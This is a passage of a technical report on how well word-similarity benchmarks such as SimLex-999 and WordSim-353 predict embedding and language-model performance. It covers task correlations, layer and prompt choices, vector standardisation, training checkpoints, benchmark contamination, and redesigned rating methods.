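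How well an embedding does on a task depends partly on the program that uses it. On the film reviews, Dict2vec came last of the six embeddings with the recurrent network, at 62.7%, and second with the convolutional one, at 88.9%. The two networks' rankings of the embeddings correlate at −0.20 on the same reviews.

### Tasks that depend more on meaning

In 2015, Schnabel and colleagues tested the six embeddings from their frequency experiment on chunking and sentiment analysis. They expected chunking to depend more on grammar and sentiment analysis more on meaning. For chunking, they added the vectors to an existing system, while for sentiment analysis they represented each film review only by the combined vectors of its words.

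| Embeddings | WordSim-353 (ρ) | Chunking (F-score) | Sentiment (F-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 0.640 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 0.548 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 0.544 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| Collobert and Weston | 0.498 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| Hellinger PCA | 0.329 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projections | 0.195 | 93.90 | 62.95 |
| No embeddings | – | 93.78 | 88.90 |

The embeddings' ranking on WordSim-353 correlates at 0.94 with their ranking on sentiment and at 0.06 with their ranking on chunking. The chunking scores differ by at most 0.22 points, but the Collobert–Weston embeddings, fourth on WordSim-353, did significantly better at chunking than all the others except TSCCA. The odd-word-out test in *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations* follows the same pattern on these embeddings, correlating above 0.97 with sentiment and poorly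 with chunking.

In the last row of the table, a classifier that used plain word counts scored 88.90 on sentiment, 13 points above the best embedding. CBOW ranked first of the six embeddings on both WordSim-353 and sentiment, but none of the six was a good choice for this task.

Schnabel and colleagues also had online workers judge the embeddings directly. For each of 100 words, the workers saw a neighbour from each embedding and picked the one closest in meaning. They picked CBOW's neighbours most often and those from random projections least often, which matches the benchmark results. The benchmarks may therefore be a reasonable guide for an application that shows people similar words, such as a thesaurus. But the match was weaker for more distant neighbours. When shown each embedding's 50th-nearest neighbour, workers preferred GloVe's to CBOW's.

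#### Which neighbours help which tasks?

In *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, Rogers, Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) tried to explain such differences by examining each word's nearest neighbours. The neighbours of *color* in one version of word2vec include *coloration* and *hue*, while those in fastText are mostly variants such as *$color* and *barcolor*. Rogers and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to call either list better without knowing what the vectors are for.

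They studied 60 embeddings, one for each combination of three training methods, four kinds of context and five vector lengths. For 908 words, they measured 21 properties of each word's neighbours, such as how many were synonyms or had the same part of speech. They also tested the embeddings on seven word-similarity tests and eight applications.

The word-similarity scores correlated poorly with performance on part-of-speech tagging, chunking and named-entity recognition. They did correlate with performance on the other five tasks: classifying the relation between two nouns, separating opinion from fact, judging the sentiment of sentences, judging the sentiment of whole reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Rogers and colleagues call this finding crucial because earlier studies had reached negative conclusions from tagging tasks alone.

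The tasks may differ because they benefit from different kinds of neighbours. Embeddings did better at tagging when a word's neighbours shared its part of speech, its grammatical form, or a prefix, suffix or stem. They did better at the other five tasks when more of the neighbours were synonyms, antonyms or otherwise linked to the word in a dictionary. Free associations, like those in the Florida norms, were only weakly useful.

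No single property was enough to predict task performance, though. Among embeddings with 500 numbers per word, GloVe had more neighbours with the same part of speech than skip-gram, but it scored 66.1 on chunking and skip-gram scored 78.2. The 60 embeddings are also variations on three methods. With 21 properties and eight tasks, some of the 168 correlations will be high by chance.

#### Ten ways of classifying sentences

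*Just Rank* (Wang, Kuo and Li, 2022) measures how well word-similarity scores predict results on ten sentence-level tasks. The table shows five of those tasks.

| Task | WordSim-353 (ρ) | SimLex-999 | MEN | Rare Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a scientific citation | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, two classes | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Opinion or fact | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
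| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

All the correlations are positive, but most are too weak to pick the best embedding. SimLex-999 averages 0.43 over the ten tasks and WordSim-353 averages 0.39, so SimLex-999 has little of the advantage it had in the window experiment. Rare Words averages 0.57, despite its unreliable ratings. SimLex-999 and WordSim-353 both have their lowest correlation with paraphrase recognition, a task that Faruqui and colleagues had suggested good word similarity might help with.

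Wang, Kuo and Li suggest that the benchmarks test distinctions few applications need. A model's Spearman's ρ rises when it orders weakly similar pairs correctly, but an application mostly needs close matches to be close and everything else to be far away. They found that post-processing methods, including Mu and Viswanath's removal of dominant directions, raised scores on a sentence-similarity test mainly for the less similar pairs. These methods usually did not help in applications and sometimes did harm. The gains Mu and Viswanath reported on word lists therefore do not guarantee better results on other tasks.

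Performance on tasks that depend on meaning doesn't always track word-similarity scores either. *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2016) tested 17 embeddings that cover English, Italian and Danish. Similarity scores for pairs of words from different languages correlated poorly with performance on parsing, as one might expect from the tagging results, and also with performance on document classification.

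### Testing on the task at hand

Faruqui and colleagues concluded in 2016 that researchers should compare embeddings on the application they care about until a better intrinsic test exists. The ranking will vary by application, but Faruqui and colleagues do not see this as a problem, because embeddings capture different information and which information is useful depends on the application.

They also point out that the applications in these studies learn how much weight to give each number in a vector. Cosine similarity has no learned weights. Suppose *marathon* has the vector (2, 0.5) and *jog* has (2, −0.5), where the first number reflects the topic and the second separates nouns from verbs. Their cosine is 0.88, so a similarity test treats them as close. A tagger can ignore the first number and use the second to tell the two words apart. An embedding can therefore contain the information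 a tagger needs even when cosine similarity barely reflects it.

Schnabel and colleagues warn against treating success on any single task as a measure of an embedding's general quality. If the goal is to perform well on a specific task, they recommend training embeddings for it. Melamud, McClosky and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings*, found that intrinsic tests tend to have a clear best type of context, while most applications need more careful tuning. Once longer vectors stopped helping, joining vectors learned from different types of context could still improve results, so the best choice for one application may be a combination of embeddings.

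The main argument for keeping the benchmarks is that they are quick to run. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, write that an intrinsic test has little value in itself, but that a fast one speeds up development if its scores correlate with performance in the application. Batchkarov and colleagues criticise word similarity on several grounds but still call it a valuable tool that gives an approximate measure of quality.

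In Schnabel and colleagues' results, the two embeddings with the lowest WordSim-353 scores were also the two worst at sentiment analysis, so an early check on those scores would have rejected them correctly. It could not have separated GloVe from TSCCA, which were almost level on both the benchmark and the task. For chunking, the same check would have wrongly rejected Hellinger PCA, which came third of the six. Whether such a check works has to be tested for each type of application, for example by running the full task on a few embeddings with very different benchmark scores.

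### Retrieval and sentence similarity

Developers now compare embedding models mainly on large collections of tasks such as MTEB, which *MMTEB* (2025) extended to many more languages. These models turn a whole sentence or document into one vector. Two of the main task types are sentence similarity, which works like SimLex-999 with sentences in place of words, and retrieval. In retrieval, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains, the model has to match a short query with a long document, which is a different kind of text.

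Minish, a developer of small, fast embedding models, publishes MTEB results alongside an average over several word-similarity lists. Across the six models in its main English comparison, the word-similarity average has a rank correlation of 0.83 with both retrieval and sentence similarity, but this correlation mostly reflects the weaker models. The best model on both tasks, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, scores 49.9 on word similarity, below the best static model's 55.2, even though it leads that model on retrieval by 42.9 to 32.7.

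An earlier comparison, Minish's *POTION* (2024), includes a more extreme case. A static model built partly from GloVe scored 58.0 on word similarity, well above all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but trailed it by 15 points on retrieval and 10 on sentence similarity. The larger model uses the context around each word, which doesn't help it on a list of isolated words.

Minish also built four versions of one static model, with and without each of two processing steps. One step compresses the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The other, Zipf weighting, shortens the vectors of common words.

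| Version | Word similarity | Sentence similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 49.18 | 68.58 | 26.14 |
| Compression only | 49.17 | 62.71 | 20.35 |
| Weighting only | 48.96 | 61.87 | 25.25 |
| Neither | 48.97 | 55.16 | 19.01 |

The word-similarity scores differ by at most 0.22 points, while sentence-similarity scores vary by 13 points and retrieval scores by 7. The weighting changes only the lengths of the word vectors, which cosine ignores, so it has no effect on word-similarity scores. But a static model represents a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, and longer vectors count for more in an average. Shortening the vectors of words like *the* lets the informative words dominate.

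Other quick checks may suit these models better. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) calculates a score from a model's internal layers without any human ratings. Across 25 embedding models, the score's correlation with MTEB results averaged 0.64 over 30 tasks and was significant on 28 of them.

Whether a model captures similarity or relatedness also matters for retrieval. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, 2026) studied 17 topic models. These are programs that find groups of words, such as *baseball*, *field*, *audience* and *win*, in a collection of documents. They scored the words in each group for similarity and for relatedness, then tested the models on three tasks across nine collections. The table shows how each score was associated with performance when the other was held constant, in standardised units.

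| Task | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning documents to the right theme | −1.01 | +1.31 |
| Finding documents from the same category | −0.88 | +1.37 |
| Finding the same documents for two synonyms | +0.34 | −0.19 |

Higher similarity scores were associated with better results only on the synonym task, and higher relatedness scores only on the other two tasks. A single score that combines similarity and relatedness would hide this difference, as would an average over SimLex-999 and MEN. The evidence is indirect for word embeddings, because Xiao and colleagues tested topic models and scored similarity and relatedness with a neural network trained on language models' ratings. On 659 word pairs rated by people, the network's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.67 for similarity and 0.51 for relatedness.

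## What do the scores say about current language models?

Most of the results so far come from static embeddings. A language model produces many vectors for the same word, because it revises each word's vector layer by layer to reflect the surrounding text. A researcher must pick one of these vectors to compute a SimLex-999 score, and that choice can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

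### Ways to take one vector per word

The simplest source of word vectors in a language model is its input table. The model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the table stores one fixed vector for each token, so it is effectively a static embedding.

Another way is to give the model the word alone and take the word's vector from one of the layers. This is quick, but a single word is an unusual input for a model trained on sentences.

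Researchers can avoid that problem by collecting sentences that contain the word, taking the word's vector from each, and averaging the vectors. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used 50 sentences from the web for each of 5,000 nouns.

Putting the word in a prompt, a short fixed text, takes less compute than averaging over 50 sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues also tried this, using "What is the meaning of the word …?" and the instructions for two word-association tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, one of their eight models, has 32 layers, and each layer gives a vector, so the 50-sentence average and the three prompts produce 128 different vectors for each noun.

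A more elaborate prompt describes the word without including it. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu and colleagues gave the language model LLaMA3-70B a list of descriptions, each followed by the word it describes. The last description had no word after it, and they used the vector the model computed just before it would supply the missing word. With 72 examples in the prompt, these vectors scored 0.776 on SimLex-999, compared with 0.464 for fastText. The score of 0.705 mentioned earlier was for 48 examples. The comparison with fastText is not quite equal, because the description specifies which sense of the word is meant, while fastText has only the word.

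### Word pieces

Language models split many words into pieces. The vocabulary of Pythia, an open language model, includes fragments such as *teasp* and *hydrocar*. A word split into several pieces has one vector per piece at each layer, and researchers usually average them.

In the input table, this average can reflect spelling more than meaning. Suppose two words each consist of two pieces and share one of them. If the vectors of the three different pieces have equal length and are at right angles, the two averages have a cosine of 0.5, whatever the words mean. Later layers can correct this because they combine information from neighbouring pieces.

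Some studies avoid the problem by using only words that are single tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) collected English words from three lists, one of which has about 333,000 entries. Only 7,521 of the words, at most about 2%, are single tokens in GPT-2 Large. These tend to be common words, because tokenizers have single tokens mainly for frequent words.

### Which layer?

A token's vector in the input table is the same in every text, and the vectors in the last layer are used to predict words. Meaning does not build up steadily between the two. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier for each layer to identify the original token from its vector. The token became harder to identify towards the middle layers, then somewhat easier, and then harder again near the end.

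*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 language models with human judgements of word triplets. It found that how agreement with people changes from layer to layer depends heavily on the model. Using the last layer of every model, or the middle one, therefore favours some models over others. Using each model's best layer is fairer only if researchers choose it on other word pairs, because otherwise they are tuning on the test.

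### When a few dimensions decide the cosine

Late layers can also score badly because of how cosine works. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five of the 768 dimensions (positions in a vector) dominated the cosine in every language model they tested. In the final layer of a model called XLNet, one dimension has an average value of 180, while the others average close to zero.

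They measured the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens, and how much of it came from the largest dimension. They then removed that dimension and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The table shows one late layer of each language model, with two static embeddings for comparison.

| Model and layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from one dimension | Variation still explained without it |
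|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 98.7% |

In BERT's layer 11, removing one of the 768 dimensions almost completely changes which tokens count as close. GPT-2 seems less affected, but removing its three largest dimensions reduces the figure from 82% to 23%.

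These dimensions have little to do with word meaning. They respond strongly to full stops and to the first token in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Testing GPT-2 on bare words puts the start of every word in first position, where the distortion is greatest. The dimensions affect the model's predictions much less than they affect the cosine. Setting them to zero in GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed which words the model predicted next.

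#### How standardising helps

The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension, by subtracting its average μ over many words and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

An invented example with three dimensions shows the effect. *Cup* is (3, 1, 40), *mug* is (3, 1, 10) and *justice* is (−1, 3, 40). The first two numbers reflect meaning, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 across the vocabulary. The third reflects something irrelevant and has an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 15.

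| Treatment | cup – mug | cup – justice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Subtract the average | −0.91 | 0.96 |
| Standardise | 0.43 | 0.29 |

In the raw vectors, *cup* is closer to *justice* than to *mug*. Subtracting the average makes this worse because the third dimension still varies far more than the other two. Dividing by the standard deviation gives all three dimensions a similar influence, which makes *cup* closer to *mug* than to *justice*.

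Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on RG-65, WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, using vectors averaged over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences per word. They excluded words with too few sentences, which left 4,577 different pairs out of about 4,900. Earlier work had found that the final layers of these models hardly correlated with human ratings. After standardising, the late layers did as well as the middle ones or better. Standardising improved the scores at every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT.

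Two other remedies were less reliable. Subtracting the average helped most models but not the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary widely, as in the invented example. Mu and Viswanath's method of removing the strongest directions failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For their newer models, Schiekiera and colleagues only subtracted the average from the vectors. That may not be enough, since these models could also have dominant dimensions.

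Standardising does not retrain the model or add information to the vectors, so the earlier low scores for late layers resulted from using raw cosine and did not accurately describe what those layers contain.

### One word, eight formats

The text around a word can matter as much as the layer. In December 2025, Ranjan tested seven text-embedding models with eight input formats: the bare word, the word with a space before it, after it or on both sides, and four short prompts. Ranjan scored every combination on SimLex-999, WordSim-353 and MEN. This table gives Spearman's ρ on SimLex-999 for five of the formats, including the best one for each model.

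| Model | Bare word | Spaces on both sides | "word: …" | "meaning: …" | "Represent the semantic concept: …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.692 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.650 | 0.641 | 0.619 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.547 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.576 | 0.569 | 0.510 |
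| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.502 | 0.550 | 0.597 | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.286 | 0.474 | 0.432 | 0.530 | 0.567 |
| voyage-3 | −0.071 | 0.391 | 0.426 | 0.457 | 0.587 |

(These figures come from the paper's full results. A summary table in the same paper differs in places. It credits Cohere's model with 0.80 on MEN, for example, while its best full result is 0.759.)

Voyage-3 does no better than random vectors on bare words. With the longest prompt, it scores 0.587 on SimLex-999, and its MEN score rises from 0.096 to 0.826. Qwen3-Embedding-8B almost doubles its SimLex-999 score. Cohere's model scores highest on bare words and gains less, from 0.600 to 0.692.

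The format also changes which model scores highest. OpenAI's smaller model ranks fifth of the seven on bare words but first with "meaning: …". All-mpnet-base-v2 ranks fourth on bare words, but the longest prompt lowers its score and puts it last.

No prompt format suits every model. "Meaning: …" scores higher than the bare word in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, while the longest prompt does so in only 15. On WordSim-353, the longest prompt raises the score of OpenAI's larger model from 0.723 to 0.811 but lowers that of all-mpnet-base-v2 from 0.744 to 0.651.

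#### Why does the format matter?

Ranjan's main explanation is that a prompt signals to the model that it should represent the word's meaning. Spaces have no meaning but also raise scores, which suggests that this explanation is only partial. Spaces on both sides of the word raise voyage-3's score from −0.071 to 0.391, about 70% of its total gain. A single space before the word gives Qwen3-Embedding-8B about three quarters of its gain.

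Spaces matter because some tokenizers treat *cat* at the start of a text and *cat* after a space as different tokens, and the version with a space is much more common in ordinary writing. Other tokenizers discard extra spaces, so BGE-large-en-v1.5 and all-mpnet-base-v2 score the same with and without them. A leading space doesn't always help, and it lowers the WordSim-353 score of OpenAI's larger model from 0.723 to 0.551.

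Adding text before a word also moves it out of first position, where Timkey and van Schijndel found the worst distortion in older models. Ranjan did not test whether voyage-3 has a similar problem. Standardising voyage-3's bare-word vectors and scoring them again would be a simple way to check.

#### Does choosing the best format inflate the scores?

Ranjan chose the best format for each model on the same pairs used to report its score, which tends to overstate the result. Readers can estimate the overstatement from the full results by picking each model's best format on MEN and looking up its SimLex-999 score in that format.

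The gains from prompting are mostly real, since most of the improvement remains when the prompt format is chosen by its score on MEN. For five of the seven models, the best format on MEN is also the best on SimLex-999, so their SimLex-999 scores would stay the same. Cohere's model would score 0.689 instead of 0.692. Only Qwen3-Embedding-8B would drop much, from 0.567 to 0.474, which is still far above its bare-word score. On WordSim-353, choosing the format this way would lower no model's score by more than 0.01.

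#### How to read a low score

These results make low scores hard to interpret. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe on recent text, and the new 300-number vectors scored 0.338 on SimLex-999. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has eight billion parameters, scores below GloVe when given bare words but well above it with a different prompt, so its low score reflects the way the vector was taken rather than what the model has learned about similarity.

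If a model scores 0.69 with some format, its vectors contain information about similarity, as long as the format was not tuned to the test pairs and the model had not seen the ratings. A score of 0.29 is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing, or another layer, format or measure of closeness might have revealed it. A fair comparison of two models tries the same layers, formats and measures on both, and chooses the best for each using word pairs that are not in the test.

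Even with a good prompt, the score still depends on comparing vectors by cosine. Xiao and colleagues tested OpenAI's larger model on their 659 human-rated pairs, using single words and cosine, and it scored 0.347 for similarity and 0.182 for relatedness. Their neural network took prompted vectors from the same model as input and scored 0.67 and 0.51 on these pairs. Some of that gain comes from its training on language models' ratings and from WordNet, which alone scores 0.620 for similarity. But the network could also weight each dimension separately, which cosine does not do.

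### Following a model through training

Word-similarity lists can also show when a model learns about meaning. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (October 2025), Isabel Papadimitriou and Jacob Prince examined the input embedding tables of two open language models at different points in training. They used 153 published checkpoints of Pythia (12 billion parameters) and 186 of OLMo (7 billion).

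In Pythia, the correlation with SimLex-999 came close to its final level within 10,000 training steps, about 7% of the total. OLMo gave very similar results. Measures of grammar, such as whether two words are the same part of speech, mostly peaked after about 15% of Pythia's training.

The same method was applied to every copy, so a poor choice of vector cannot easily explain the rise. This makes comparing copies over time safer than comparing unrelated models. Dominant dimensions also distort the input table less than they distort later layers. Papadimitriou and Prince compared vectors by the rank order of their entries, which limits the influence of very large values, and got almost identical results with ordinary cosine.

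#### Only words in the tokenizer

Pythia and OLMo share a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens, of which about 28,000 are whole words or the beginnings of words.

Papadimitriou and Prince could test only pairs in which both words have their own entry in the model's vocabulary. This leaves at least 983 of the 999 pairs in SimLex-999. They give no count for WordSim-353, where names such as *Maradona* and *Arafat* are more likely to be split into several tokens, so it is unclear how closely their WordSim-353 results can be compared with scores on the full list.

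High coverage of SimLex-999 does not mean high coverage of English, because words get their own tokens by being frequent. The result therefore describes how quickly a model learns common words. Papadimitriou and Prince also looked at which tokens moved closest together after step 20,000, when the benchmark correlations had levelled off. Almost all were rare or technical words and their variants, such as *redshift* and *redshifts*, *diode* and *diodes*, or *tumours* and *tumors*, so a flat SimLex-999 score doesn't show that the table has stopped learning about meaning.

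#### Similarity before relatedness

At the end of training, Pythia's table correlated at 0.56 with the similarity subset of WordSim-353 and 0.21 with the relatedness subset. GloVe's figures were 0.59 and 0.50. These correlations are not directly comparable with the others in this report, because Papadimitriou and Prince used Kendall's τ, which usually comes out lower than Spearman's ρ. Kendall's τ considers every possible set of two items. It is the share that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For scores that follow a bell curve, 0.56 and 0.21 correspond to a ρ of about 0.75 and 0.31.

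Pythia's table thus nearly matches GloVe on similarity but is far behind on relatedness. This may be because a language model, unlike GloVe, has later layers that combine words and can compute connections such as *movie–star*, so the table doesn't need to store as many of them. If so, the low relatedness score describes only the table, not the whole model.

Phan-Tat and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 with vectors for words in particular grammatical roles, though these vectors don't come from a language model. For words used as the object of a verb, their best method scored a ρ of 0.611 on the similarity subset and 0.251 on the relatedness subset. They report that these scores cover 133 of the 203 similarity pairs (66%) and 178 of the 252 relatedness pairs (71%). The other pairs were excluded because a word must occur at least 100 times in a role to get a vector for it.

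### Asking the model for a rating

A researcher can avoid choosing a vector by asking the model how similar two words are. In Trott's study, GPT-4 scored 0.86 on SimLex-999 and 0.81 on SimVerb-3500 this way.

The SimLex-999 result is higher than any of the cosine scores above, partly because the model receives nearly the same instructions as the human raters. It is told that *car* and *tyre* are related but not similar, so it can rate pairs accordingly. The cosine between two word vectors is the same whether a benchmark measures similarity or relatedness, so one set of vectors cannot match both kinds of rating equally well.

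Trott also found that GPT-4 rated antonyms in SimVerb-3500 an average of 2.5 points higher than people did. On SimLex-999, its largest errors included *wife–husband*, *south–north* and *groom–bride*. GPT-4 apparently gave some weight to what opposites have in common, even though its instructions were to rate how close the words were to being synonyms. It also made larger errors on concrete words than on abstract ones.

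Smaller models do worse. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave several models and human participants the same words and instructions.

| Source of the similarity scores | Correlation with human ratings (ρ) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ratings | 0.736 |
| Gemma2-9b, ratings | 0.658 |
| GloVe, vectors | 0.643 |
| Llama3-8b, ratings | 0.586 |
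| Mistral-7b, ratings | 0.532 |
| OpenAI's Ada, vectors | 0.437 |

Vectors from GloVe, a method published in 2014, matched human ratings more closely than the ratings from Llama3-8b or Mistral-7b did. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how models from late 2026 would score.

#### Ratings and vectors can disagree

A small model that rates word similarity poorly may still have good vectors but fail to use the information in them when answering a question. Linhardt and colleagues found that even small models can have internal vectors that agree with human judgements about as well as people agree with each other. The quality of the models' answers depended strongly on size, and matched that of their vectors only in the largest models tested.

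The type of question also affects the scores. Schiekiera and colleagues tested eight models on the same 5,000 nouns in two ways. In one task, the model picked the two words most related to a given noun from a list of 16. In the other, it gave five words associated with the noun. They computed similarity scores from each task and compared them with the cosines between the model's internal vectors. The scores from the list task matched the cosines much better than those from free association. They attribute this to free answers ranging over so many words that two nouns seldom share any.

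A direct rating and a cosine are therefore separate measurements, and a table that ranks models by whichever is available compares different things.

### Could the models have seen the ratings?

The benchmark files have been on the web for years, and language models learn from web text. A model that had memorised SimLex-999 could give the right scores without judging how similar the words are. Conde and colleagues warn of this problem for all published word ratings, because reproducing a known rating is weak evidence of how well a model would rate new words.

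None of the studies discussed here reports a recall test for RG-65, WordSim-353 or SimLex-999 specifically. Trott applied a detection method to GPT-4 and found evidence against contamination, but the discussion of the result does not specify which of the six datasets the test covered. One of the six, a set of ratings of how much a word's sound resembles its meaning, was published after GPT-4 was trained. GPT-4 still agreed with the average rating at least as well as a typical rater did, which recall cannot explain. This shows that GPT-4 can make that kind of word judgement, but not that it did so for SimLex-999 instead of recalling the ratings.

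GPT-4's errors also make it very unlikely that it memorized either dataset completely. A model reproducing the SimVerb-3500 ratings from memory would not consistently rate antonyms too high, and one reproducing the SimLex-999 ratings would score close to 1 instead of 0.86. GPT-4 could still have memorized some of the pairs, and newer models could have memorized more.

Language models seem to memorise other published test material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined four well-known psychological questionnaires and found signs of contamination, generally stronger in the larger models of a family. Questionnaires appear on many websites in the same wording, so they may be easier to memorise than a file of 999 numbers. In that study, it was also hard to establish how well a model would do if it had never seen the material. Word ratings present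 the same difficulty, because a model would put *vanish–disappear* near 10 whether it had judged the similarity well or memorised the rating.

Decimals could help show whether a model is judging similarity or recalling published scores. SimLex-999 gives *clothes–closet* a score of 1.96, and judgement alone might lead a model to 2 but not reliably to 1.96. A researcher could ask for the exact published scores and count how often the model gets the second decimal right. Another check could use the new ratings that Welty and colleagues collected for WordSim-353. A model that rates *Arafat–peace* at about 6.7, as raters did around 2002, instead of the later 1.2 may be repeating the original scores, although it could also have learned the older view from older text.

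The surest protection is to use ratings that the model cannot have seen. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* recommends creating new test items, or searching the training data where it is public. Conde and colleagues suggest using ratings that researchers collected themselves or that were published after a model's training data ends, though outsiders often cannot verify that date. Cosines are probably less exposed than direct ratings, because memorising a number in a file doesn't by itself move two word vectors closer together. But several of Ranjan's models are commercial, and their developers do not disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot rule out that it included these word pairs.

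## Do redesigned datasets and tests fix the weaknesses?

Ratings that a model cannot have memorised can still have every other fault of the classic lists. Researchers have therefore also changed what raters do, which words they see and how models are scored. Most of these redesigns address only one fault.

### Ranking candidates for a single word

SimLex-999 scores *smart–dumb* at 0.55 and *winter–summer* at 2.38, so a model loses points if it ranks *smart–dumb* above *winter–summer*. In *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task*, Avraham and Goldberg (2016) object that this comparison has no right answer. Raters knew that opposites should score low, but each had to decide how low. Avraham and Goldberg find it almost as unnatural to compare *cat–pet* with *winter–season*, because the pairs share no word.

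In this method, the dataset's builder first chooses one relation, such as the one between a word and its category. Raters then see a target word and several candidates that all have this relation to it, and rank the candidates by similarity to the target. For *singer*, the candidates could be *musician*, *performer*, *artist* and *person*. The dataset also contains random words (*laptop*) and distractors, which are related to the target in some other way (*song*, *dancer*). Raters never see either kind, because the method always ranks both below the candidates.

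The rankings become a set of comparisons between two words, each weighted by how far the raters agreed. If a share R of the raters put the first word higher, the weight is |2R − 1|, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they split evenly. A model's score is the total weight of the comparisons it gets right, divided by the total weight of all comparisons. Avraham and Goldberg illustrate the method with these figures for *singer*:

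| Comparison | Share preferring the first word | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| musician over person | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| artist over person | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| musician over performer | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| musician over song | 1 (by rule) | 1 |
| musician over laptop | 1 (by rule) | 1 |

The weights add up to 3.6. A model whose only mistake is to swap *musician* and *performer* scores 3.4/3.6 = 0.94. One whose only mistake is to rank *person* above *musician* scores 2.8/3.6 = 0.78. Spearman's ρ doesn't take into account how much the raters agreed.

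Avraham and Goldberg built two small datasets of Hebrew nouns, one for words and their categories (476 pairs) and one for members of the same category (207 pairs). Between 18 and 20 people ranked each group of candidates. After they removed about 18% of the raters for low agreement, the average correlation between two raters was 0.646 on the first dataset and 0.659 on the second. Both figures are only slightly above the 0.61 for nouns in SimLex-999, but the Hebrew datasets had no unrelated pairs, which are easy to rate and would have raised agreement.

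The method also shows where a model goes wrong. These are the scores of a word2vec model trained on Hebrew Wikipedia:

| Type of comparison | Words and categories | Members of one category |
|---|---|---|
| Between two candidates | 0.763 | 0.822 |
| Candidate against distractor | 0.625 | 0.833 |
| Candidate against random word | 0.864 | 0.967 |
| All | 0.718 | 0.864 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 on this measure, so 0.625 is poor. Word2vec often places a merely related word closer to the target than the target's own category. A single ρ for the whole list (0.451 for this dataset) would not show that.

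The drawback is that someone has to choose the relation in advance. *Dancer* is a distractor for *singer* in a dataset about categories, but it would be a correct answer in a dataset about members of one category. The method makes the definition of similarity explicit, but it doesn't settle which definition is best. It also needs a separate dataset for each relation, and two sets of Hebrew nouns are too few to show how well it would work on a large scale.

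### Choosing the most and least related pair

Best-worst scaling keeps a single list but replaces numerical ratings with choices. Asaadi, Mohammad and Kiritchenko (2019) used it in *Big BiRD* to build BiRD, a set of 3,345 English pairs in which at least one term is a two-word phrase, such as *ageing population*. They wanted to avoid known problems with rating scales, such as that different people use different parts of a scale and the same person can rate inconsistently.

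Raters saw four word pairs at a time and picked the most related and the least related. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons. If pair A is the most related and pair D the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and both B and C rank above D, so only the order of B and C remains unknown.

Each pair appeared in eight different sets of four, and about eight people judged each set, giving about 64 judgements per pair. A pair's score is the share of judgements in which people picked it as most related, minus the share in which they picked it as least related, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If people picked a pair as most related in 40 of 64 judgements and as least related in 4, the difference is 36/64 = 0.56, and the rescaled score is 0.78.

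To measure reliability, Asaadi and colleagues randomly split the responses to each set of four into two halves, calculated scores from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.937. Because this figure measures agreement between two averages, it should be compared with the reliability of other averaged ratings, not with SimLex-999's 0.67, which measures agreement between two individuals.

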